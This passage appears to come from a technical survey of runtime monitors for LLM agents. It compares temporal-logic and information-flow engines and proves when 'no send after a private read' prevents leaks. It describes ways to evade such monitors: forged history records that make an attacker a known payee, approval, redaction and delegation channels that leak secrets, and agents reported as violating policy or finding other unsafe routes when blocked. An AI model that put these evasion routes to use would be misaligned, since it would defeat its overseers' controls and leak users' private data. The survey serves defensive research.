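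*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes Invariant Guardrails as a gateway whose rules match patterns in the trace, such as one call followed by another. A two-state security automaton can check this pattern, which matches whenever the two calls occur in that order, even if the second uses nothing from the first. The paper criticizes the gateway because it has no formal semantics and does not check for conflicting rules.

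Their own engine, ContrAgent, is closer to Schneider's construction. A developer writes each rule in temporal logic, and the engine treats it as a finite automaton that reads one agent action at a time. One example requires an approval, forbids refunds before it, and limits each refund to $42. In symbols, where U means "until" and G means "always",

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42).

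| Proposed call | Approval so far? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| refund of $30 | No | Block |
| approval | No | Allow |
| refund of $50 | Yes | Block |
| refund of $40 | Yes | Allow |

The engine removes a blocked call from the monitored trace, so the blocked $30 refund does not count as a violation. It stores running totals in counters outside the automaton, so the automaton stays finite.

To avoid building the whole automaton, ContrAgent keeps only the part of the formula that the rest of the run still has to satisfy, and simplifies it after each action. It reports a violation once this remainder simplifies to "false". Xiao and colleagues note that these reports are always correct but can come after the first bad prefix. When a report comes late, the engine has already allowed the action that made the violation unavoidable.

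Some rules about order also have to identify whom or what an earlier call concerned. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, developed, has a rule for an online shop's support agent. Before the agent fetches the details of an order, it must have looked up the customer by email, and three conditions must hold:

- The lookup succeeded.
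- The customer it returned owns the order.
- The order exists.

Without the second condition, a customer could identify themselves correctly and then read someone else's order. The engine checks ownership by querying the shop's database, so it relies on information that may not appear in the earlier calls. Another rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In a test where a customer demanded a refund to a different account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted it even though its instructions contained the policy. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

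### Rules that compare values

VIGIL can require that two calls involve the same value. Its main example is a program that processes video from a car. One tool estimates the camera's motion, a second uses the estimate to find moving objects, and a third validates data. The policy requires validation of every estimate before use. Slightly simplified, the rule is

prec(warp with transform = x, validate with target = x),

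where prec(a, b) means that a may occur only after b, and `warp` is the call that uses the estimate. If the agent has validated a different file, a rule that mentioned only the two kinds of call would accept the run. VIGIL blocks it, because no earlier validation has the same x.

*VIGIL* calls this a value-flow condition, but the engine tests whether two recorded values are equal, not whether one came from the other. For the validation rule, this test errs toward blocking calls. If the agent renames the estimate after validating it, the engine finds no match and blocks a harmless call. A rule against sending a value from a private file would instead miss leaks, since a paraphrase of the secret is a different value.

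On 152 labeled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. A language model drafts the rules from written specifications, but ordinary software validates them and makes the decisions during the run.

ContrAgent compares values to resist prompt injection. It blocks a call with lasting effects if the target appeared in a tool result, the user did not name it, and it is not among the task's legitimate targets. In replays of AgentDojo runs with 22 models, this reduced the attack success rate from 18% to 5.3%. The rules used AgentDojo's list of legitimate effects for each task, which a deployed engine would not have. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call. The rest used arguments that were legitimate values, so comparing values did not flag them.

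Tether compares labels, which persist when data moves from file to file. Suppose `servers.csv` is sensitive and `report.txt` is public at first.

| Command | Label of `report.txt` before | Decision | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | public | Allow | public |
| Copy `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | public | Allow | sensitive |
| Upload `report.txt` | sensitive | Block | sensitive |

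The two uploads are identical commands. The rule "no upload after copying a sensitive file" would also block the second one, but it would block later uploads of unrelated public files too. Tether allows those uploads because the model never receives the copied file's contents, so the copy does not make the agent's context sensitive. This makes Tether more precise than an event-order rule when data moves directly between files. Once the model reads a sensitive file, however, the context label rises, and Tether treats everything the model writes afterwards as sensitive.

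Within a script, *Tether* also infers data flow from order. If the script reads one file and later writes another, *Tether* treats this as a flow from the first to the second, even if the written text is unrelated to what was read. This can cause false alarms, but *Tether* doesn't have to reconstruct what the script did with the data.

### Responses to a violation

Most of these engines decide on each call before it takes effect, so Ray's theorem about gates applies to them. An engine that leaves compliant runs unchanged can therefore enforce only safety properties. The engines differ in what state they keep and how they handle a forbidden call.

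| Engine | What it remembers | Response | Closest kind of monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The current policy | Block the call | Security automaton that ignores earlier calls |
| AgentSpec | The run so far, if a condition uses it | Stop, ask the user, perform a set action, or have the model reconsider | Security automaton, or one that also inserts actions |
| ContrAgent | The remaining formula and counters | Block, substitute a safe call, or ask a human | Security automaton that refuses single steps |
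| Agent-C | Calls, results and the state of the tools | Have the model generate a different call | Gate with access to outside facts |
| VIGIL | The full list of events | Block and identify the offending call | Gate that depends on the whole history |
| Tether | Labels and the agent's privilege level | Discard the command's effects | Gate that delays the effects of one command |

Agent-C can intervene before the model has finished writing a call. It translates the rules into a formula and uses a *solver*, a program that decides whether a formula can be true, to check the partial call against the trace. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C has the model generate that part again. This requires access to the model's probabilities for the next piece of text. Commercial providers do not expose all of these, so with their models Agent-C has to request a whole new call.

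Tether can also stop an upload hidden inside a script. It runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back its network traffic. If the recorded actions comply with the policy, Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. This resembles the buffer of an edit automaton, except that Tether never buffers more than one command at a time.

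Tether's policy language is written in the proof assistant Lean. Proofs in Lean show, for example, that a blocked action leaves the labels unchanged and that the order of the rules does not matter. A designer can also prove that a policy implies a simpler requirement, such as no network access after reading a sensitive file. The proofs cover the policy, but users have to trust the software that infers actions from operating-system requests.

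On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all attacks within its scope, with false-alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. The scope excludes runs that interact with untraced systems, such as databases and background programs, and attacks whose harm lies only in the meaning of what the agent writes.

None of these responses can guarantee that an agent eventually does something. ContrAgent can require that the agent's next action after a trigger be a specific tool call, and reject every other action. But the session may still end before the agent makes that call, as with Schneider's payment policy. If a rule only requires the call at some later point, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent never makes the call. VIGIL also checks such rules only at the end of the run.

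### What recorded attacks reveal about order rules

Kekatos and colleagues tested rules about order on recorded runs from existing benchmarks, without running any agents. They used MonPoly, an established monitor for a temporal logic that can refer to data and elapsed time. Their five general rules share one form, in which an action from a risky class requires an earlier approval. For deletions and similar actions, the rule is

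always, for every a: destructive(a) → approved(a) at some earlier point.

The other four classes are disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, and controlling or configuring a device. Software assigned each tool to a class based on keywords in the tool's name.

The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo (70.1%). In STAC, a collection of attacks built from individually harmless calls, they flagged 347 of 483 (71.8%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%, 95% interval 22% to 38%). Kekatos and colleagues consider this rate acceptable for selecting runs for human review but too high for blocking calls automatically. In the banking tasks, where legitimate users also transfer money, the rules flagged 79% of harmless runs.

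We can learn little about order from these results, because the recordings contain almost no approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined contains one, so every risky action violated its rule, and a keyword filter would have given the same verdicts. In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message at the start and so can't approve anything later. In τ-bench, users talk with a customer-service agent throughout, and in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs the user gives permission before the agent changes something.

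The two rules that used more of the history were more precise. One flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. The other flags an email only if no earlier tool result listed the recipient as a contact.

| Tasks | Rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
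| Banking | Transfers to unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work | Any outgoing data without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work | Emails to unknown recipients | 39.2% | 10.9% |

This table includes only 25 harmless runs for banking and 46 for office work. Across all the models in AgentDojo's records, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs. It could not have added any, because it flags only some of the transfers that the general rule flags.

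An attacker can also target the history. Kekatos and colleagues inserted into each flagged run one line that named the attacker's account or address in the format of a genuine record. The engine treated the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the flagged banking runs and as a known contact in 99% of the office runs. A stricter rule accepts a name only from the result of a lookup that the agent itself made. This rule stopped all the tested attacks and did not change the rates in the table, but it would not help if the attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

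Misclassified tools also affected the results. The keyword "ack", meant to detect acknowledgments, matched every tool name containing "slack". Inviting a user to a Slack channel therefore counted as approval for everything that followed. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and a similar error, the share of AgentDojo attacks detected rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

The benchmarks also lack timestamps, which are needed to test rules such as "no export unless the user consented within the last 24 hours". They don't record which sources are trustworthy or how each call changed the system's state. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the data's source and an identifier for the approval. Their study replayed fixed recordings, so it cannot show what an agent would do after an engine blocked a call.

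### How many requirements need order?

*Symbolic guardrails* are checks in ordinary program code that do not depend on a model's judgment. Hong and colleagues examined which safety requirements these guardrails can enforce. Of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks they reviewed, about 61% gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only vague ones, such as refusing anything "unsafe". For a closer analysis, they chose two benchmarks with precise rules and added a third, on medical records, with rules generated by language models.

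| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Enforceable ones covered by checking a call's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline customer service) | 51 | 42 | 81% |
| CAR-bench (voice assistant in a car) | 18 | 17 | 65% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 57 | 34 | 47% |

In total, code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Only five of the 93 needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, and all five were in the medical benchmark. Most of the others needed only a check on one call, such as whether the ticket an agent is about to cancel belongs to the customer. The rules that depended on order were simple, such as blocking all other tools until the user has logged in.

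One group of requirements that code could not enforce concerns order. For example, the airline agent must ask for the customer's details before it asks about the trip. The agent asks both questions in conversation, not through tool calls, so a check on tool calls has no events to compare. The other groups concern tone, invented information and common sense.

The benchmarks contain few order rules partly because all three test agents with a narrow task and only the tools it requires. Hong and colleagues give an airline agent without internet access as a typical case. Such an agent has few ways to send private data to outsiders. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, which may have file access and an internet connection, had precise rules that applied to all tasks, so the study cannot show how often those agents need rules about order.

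Hong and colleagues also ran agents with and without the guardrails. Without guardrails, agents violated at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks, even though their instructions included the requirements. With guardrails, the rate was necessarily zero, because the checks used to count violations now blocked them. The agents completed at least as many tasks with guardrails as without. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% on CAR-bench and from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks, where the difference was not statistically significant.

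Tests of other engines gave similar results. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed while complying rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. In customer-service tests, adding ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks the agent refused or was stopped from completing from 32% to 98%. Its completion of permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90%. When the same procedures were put in the agent's instructions instead, completion of permitted tasks fell to 64%.

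Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, report a less favorable result from one of the 38 studies they reviewed. An engine blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that only one study supports this finding. The results may differ partly because of how the engines respond to a blocked call. The guardrails of Hong and colleagues return an error message that names the violated requirement, and the agents often used it to find a permitted alternative.

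## How well does an event-order rule stand in for information flow?

The rule "no external send after a private read" is a proxy for noninterference. The strict form of the rule guarantees noninterference under a few assumptions, but it also blocks many harmless runs. Most looser versions that allow those runs lose the guarantee.

### When the strict rule implies noninterference

As a condition on traces alone, the rule does not imply noninterference. Consider an agent with these two traces:

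- send m0, read → 0
- send m1, read → 1

Neither trace contains a send after a read, yet the email reveals the secret bit h. The agent must have known h before it read the entry, perhaps from an earlier session. The definitions of Ngo and colleagues have the same gap. Their version of "no send after a file read" restricts the order of two special outputs, while noninterference concerns high inputs. A program that copies a high input to a low output without producing the "read" output satisfies their rule but violates noninterference.

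A proof therefore needs assumptions that connect reads to secrets and sends to what outsiders observe:

1. Secrets enter only through listed private reads. Every other action returns a result that does not depend on the secret, given what the agent has done so far.
2. Every channel through which the run can affect what an outsider observes counts as a send.
3. If the prompt or the agent's memory may already contain a secret, the monitor starts in the state it would have after a private read.

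The agent may act at random. Let h now stand for all the private data, ℓ for the low inputs, and r for the list of random draws that the language model uses to choose its words. Then ℓ, h and r together determine the whole run. Garby and colleagues treat randomness similarly. Their interpreter is deterministic given a source of model responses, and they prove that choosing this source at random gives the probabilities that their language's definition specifies.

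Let sent(ℓ, h, r) be the sequence of external sends that take effect under the monitor. The claim is that

sent(ℓ, h, r) = sent(ℓ, h′, r) for all ℓ, h, h′ and r.

To prove it, compare the run on h with the run on h′, using the same low inputs and the same draws.

1. If the monitor starts in the state after a private read, neither run sends anything, and the claim holds.
2. Otherwise, both runs start with the same context. Until the first private read, the agent has the same context and the same draws in both, so it attempts the same actions. These return the same results, and outsiders who reply are replying to the same messages.
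3. The two runs therefore reach their first private read at the same step, or neither reaches one. Up to that point, they have sent the same messages.
4. After the first private read, the agent may behave differently in the two runs, but the monitor blocks every send in both.

If the draws do not depend on h, each sequence of messages also has the same probability for h and h′, so the strict rule gives probabilistic noninterference.

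For example, suppose the calendar assistant asks the outsider a question before it reads the private entry.

| Attempted action | When h = 0 | When h = 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | send "Which week?" | send "Which week?" | Allow |
| Read the entry | read → 0 | read → 1 | Allow |
| Save a private draft | save m0 | save m1 | Allow |
| Answer the outsider | send m0 | send m1 | Block |

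The outsider receives only the question in both runs. The timing of the messages reveals nothing either, because the agent sends them all before it gets access to the secret. The outsider also can't tell whether the agent later finished, ran forever or was blocked. The guarantee is therefore stronger than termination-insensitive noninterference, which most label monitors provide.

### How the assumptions can fail

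The list of private reads has to depend on the tool and its arguments, not on what the tool returns. Suppose the monitor scans each result and treats a read as private only if it finds something confidential. An assistant that searches the inbox and then always sends m0 could have these traces:

- search inbox → nothing confidential, send m0
- search inbox → interview invitation, send blocked

The outsider receives an email only if there is no invitation. Without the monitor, this assistant would have leaked nothing. The interceptor in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) scans results for protected records in this way, so the proof does not cover it. Likewise, if the monitor starts in the restricted state only when the memory actually contains a secret, its starting state can reveal that secret.

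Restrictions on stored data also have to persist from one session to the next. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep data between queries, preserves them by taking its initial labels from the stored state. Without such labels, an agent could save "Wednesday" in one session and email it in the next, even though the second session contains no private read.

A block can itself reveal a secret. Chong warns in *Language-Based Security* that a mechanism that modifies a program's behavior is an information channel. Suppose an agent tries to send an email only when a secret h equals 1, and the system posts a public error message after each block. The error message reveals h, so it has to count as a send. Similarly, if the system starts a fresh session without restrictions after a block, any email the new session sends shows that the first session attempted a send, so the new session should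 start in the restricted state.

### Harmless runs that the rule blocks

The rule blocks some harmless agents, such as A, that satisfy noninterference. A could avoid the block by sending m0 before reading the entry. In principle, a similar change works for any harmless agent. The agent first runs with a made-up calendar entry and sends the resulting emails, then reads the real entry for its private work. Since its emails don't depend on the entry, outsiders receive the same messages as before, provided the run with the made-up entry finishes. This is secure multi-execution with the low copy running first. The rule therefore restricts the order in which an agent works more than the messages it can send, but a developer may have to run the model twice to send the same messages without breaking the rule.

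The strict rule, which blocks every send after a private read and nothing else, is the most permissive event-order rule that prevents every leak by any agent. Any rule that allows more must allow some sequence of actions in which a send follows a private read. An agent could always perform these kinds of action in this order and put the secret it has read into that send. Because the rule depends only on the kinds of action and their order, it would allow every run of this agent, and the secret would leak. A designer who wants to allow more has to use further information, such as the recipient of a message or the agent's behavior in another run.

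### One label for the whole context

Coarse label tracking gives the same result as the strict rule. Suppose a monitor keeps a single label L for everything in the agent's context, as Tether does with its context label, and allows a send only while L is low. L starts high if the memory may contain secrets, and low otherwise.

High data raises L and nothing lowers it, so the monitor has only two states:

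| Value of L | Next action | Decision | New value of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | private read | Allow | high |
| low | anything else | Allow | low |
| high | external send | Block | high |
| high | anything else | Allow | high |

These are the states `nfr` and `fr` of the automaton for "no send after a file read". If the results of the listed private reads, and no others, are labeled high, the two monitors block the same sends in every run, and the noninterference proof applies to both.

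The basic planner that Costa and colleagues describe, before they add hidden variables, keeps such a label for the whole conversation. Chong calls this label a *high-water mark*, the highest security level of any data that a container has received so far. The monitor treats everything in the container, which for a language-model agent is the context, as if it came from that level.

The equivalence extends to labels that list permitted readers, as in FIDES. Let R be the set of people who may read everything in the context. Under the "permitted flow" policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the agent may then send data only to people in R, which shrinks as the agent reads:

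| Document read | Its permitted readers | R afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | Ana, Ben, Cem |
| salary list | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| board minutes | Ben, Cem | Ben |

R contains the people who may read everything the agent has read. The label therefore combines one event-order rule for each person, such as "no send to Cem after reading a document that Cem may not read". After the agent has read both documents, R contains only Ben, whichever document it read first.

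Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that such a label can only become more restrictive, and only a limited number of times. In a long task it may therefore exclude almost everyone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. FIDES avoids some of this by hiding results in separately labeled variables, but the equivalence with the ordering rule then no longer holds.

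### Exempt recipients

The rule is less restrictive if it lets the agent write to people on an exempt list after a private read. The monitor then enforces the trace property "no send to anyone outside the exempt list after a private read". This is still a safety property, because every bad prefix ends with such a send. The interceptor in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* includes such an exemption. It runs any call whose destination is on a trusted list and blocks calls to destinations on an untrusted list. For other destinations, it can check the content with a separate model or ask the data's owner for consent.

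Suppose Ana is on the exempt list, and an agent has these traces:

- read → 0, send m0 to Ana
- read → 1, send m1 to Ana

Both runs satisfy the rule, and Ana's email depends on h. If Ana may read the private entry, this is not a leak. The designer can treat messages to exempt recipients as high outputs. The earlier proof then applies to everyone else, because the two runs send the same messages before the first private read, and only exempt recipients can receive messages after it. The rule therefore guarantees noninterference for all other recipients, as long as the exempt recipients don't pass the information on.

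The guarantee fails if the list reflects a different kind of trust. A colleague may be a reliable correspondent but have no right to know about the interview. Reader labels handle this better because they depend on which documents the agent has read.

Information can also return through an exempt recipient. Suppose Ana copies "Wednesday" from the agent's email into a public document. In a later session, the agent could produce the trace "read public document → Wednesday, send m1 to outsider". This trace contains no private read, but the email still depends on h. The first assumption fails because a secret entered through an unlisted read.

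Checking the content of messages to unlisted recipients doesn't restore the guarantee, because comparing "Wednesday works" with the private entry would show no text in common.

### Approval before sending

A second relaxation allows a send after a private read if the user approves it. In its simplest form, the monitor enforces "every external send after a private read has an approval between the two". This trace satisfies the rule:

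read → 1, user approves m0, send m1.

The approval was for a different message. Kravchenko and colleagues prevent this by tying each approval to the exact call that the system will execute and allowing it only once. Even with this stricter rule, agent B can leak:

- read → 0, user approves m0, send m0
- read → 1, user approves m1, send m1

The user sees a true and harmless message each time. A user who would approve the emails of agents A and C would approve both of agent B's. Even a user who knows h would have to know what the agent would have written for the other value to tell whether the email leaks h.

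Approval can even create a leak. Suppose agent A proposes m0 regardless of the secret h, and a cautious user approves it when h = 0 but refuses when there is a confidential interview. The outsider now receives an email only when h = 0, so the user's decision reveals the secret.

The stricter rule guarantees that someone approved each message the agent sends after a private read. Kravchenko and colleagues describe their guarantee as authorized and audited release, "not general noninterference". The guarantee also depends on who gives the approval. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a yes-or-no answer contains little information but can still decide whether confidential data leaves an organization. The person or system that answers must therefore have the authority to release the data. An approval can also become outdated if, for instance, a contact changes before the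 message is sent.

### Redaction between reading and sending

A third relaxation requires the agent to call a redaction tool between a private read and a later send. As an event-order rule, it enforces "every external send after a private read has a redaction call between the two". An agent can satisfy it by redacting an unrelated document:

read → 1, redact report, send m1.

Kravchenko and colleagues distinguish between a condition on the history, which only requires that some action took place, and a *sanitizer*, which replaces the value itself. A stronger rule can require the agent to send only text that the redaction tool has returned. Let ρ(m) be the redacted version of message m. Agent B then has these traces:

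- read → 0, redact m0, send ρ(m0)
- read → 1, redact m1, send ρ(m1)

The emails still reveal h unless ρ(m0) = ρ(m1). A tool that removes names and meeting titles leaves both messages unchanged, since neither contains any. Restricting the tool to a short list of standard replies limits the leak but does not remove it. Kravchenko and colleagues likewise note that closed lists of values still provide a low-bandwidth channel.

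Even if a tool replaced every message with "Thank you", an agent could still leak h by sending a message only when h = 1. The recipient would learn about h from whether a message arrived.

Redaction works better if it happens before the agent reads the data. Suppose the calendar tool returns ρ(entry), in which "busy" replaces the reason for each busy slot. If the result is the same for every possible reason, reading it is not a private read under the first assumption. The agent can still send emails, and the noninterference proof still holds for the reasons. Pandey and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the agent generates each disclosure only from the data that its purpose authorizes. They note that this requires an extra run and loses any benefit of the hidden details.

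### What counts as a send

All these guarantees hold only if, as Schneider requires, the definition of Send covers every way of sending a message. Many AI agent actions that look like reads or internal steps also send information.

For example, after reading the private entry, an agent could fetch one public page when h = 0 and another when h = 1. Whoever runs the website would learn h from the request. Restricting the agent to a single page doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could still fetch that page only when h = 1. Costa and colleagues note that a public web search can have visible effects, such as changes in a website's visitor statistics. Any request to an outside server after a private read should therefore count as a send.

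With shared files, the outsider may gain access before the agent learns the secret:

share notes with outsider, read → 1, write m1 to notes.

This trace complies if only sharing counts as a send, so writing to a file that an outsider can open must count as a send too. If the agent writes to a private file instead, reading that file in a later session must count as a private read.

Delegation can split a violation between two traces. Suppose each agent has its own monitor:

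- first agent: read → 1, delegate "offer Wednesday"
- second agent: receive "offer Wednesday", send m1

Neither monitor detects a send after a private read. In the system of Kravchenko and colleagues, a new agent inherits the label of the agent that created it, so the second agent would start in the restricted state. If a delegated agent reads private data and returns an answer, the delegating agent's monitor has to count receiving that answer as a private read.

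*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also notes that processing records on a hosted service discloses them to that service. An agent that runs on a hosted language model typically sends its context to the provider at every step, so under the strict rule it would have to stop right after its first private read. In practice, the designer has to exempt messages to the model provider.

An agent's final answer can also be a send. *PACE* includes the answer in its list of outward events, and *SPA* checks each item it displays against a policy, as it does for tool inputs. This matters when the reader, such as a customer talking to a company's support agent, is not allowed to see the private data.

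When a tool reads and sends in one call, the system of Kravchenko and colleagues computes the label the context would have after the call and checks the recipient against that label. Likewise, the two-state automaton should make the transition for the read first, then check whether the new state allows the send.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains that listing an effect a tool cannot have in these definitions may block harmless work, while omitting a real effect may let a violation through. A definition can also become wrong without any change to the rules. If an update makes a tool forward its data to an outside service, calling the tool becomes a send, even though its name and arguments stay the same.

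The table below compares the rules, assuming complete definitions of private reads and sends and the correct starting state.

| Rule | Guarantee | Further assumptions | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No external send after a private read | Noninterference for all outsiders | Outsiders do not learn about blocks | All that send after a private read, including those of A and C |
| No external send while the context's single label is high | The same | The same, and correct labels | The same |
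| After a private read, send only to exempt recipients | Noninterference for everyone else | The same as for the strict rule, and exempt recipients may know the data and do not pass it on | All that write to anyone else after a private read |
| After a private read, send only messages that the user has approved | Someone approved each message, but it may depend on the secret | The approver has the authority to release the data, and each approval covers one exact call | Those in which the user refuses a harmless message |
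| After a private read, send only after a redaction call | A redaction call took place, but the message may depend on the secret | None | Those that send harmless messages without a redaction call |
| Redact private data before the agent reads it, then allow sends | Noninterference for the removed details | The redacted data is the same whatever those details are | None, but the agent cannot use the removed details |
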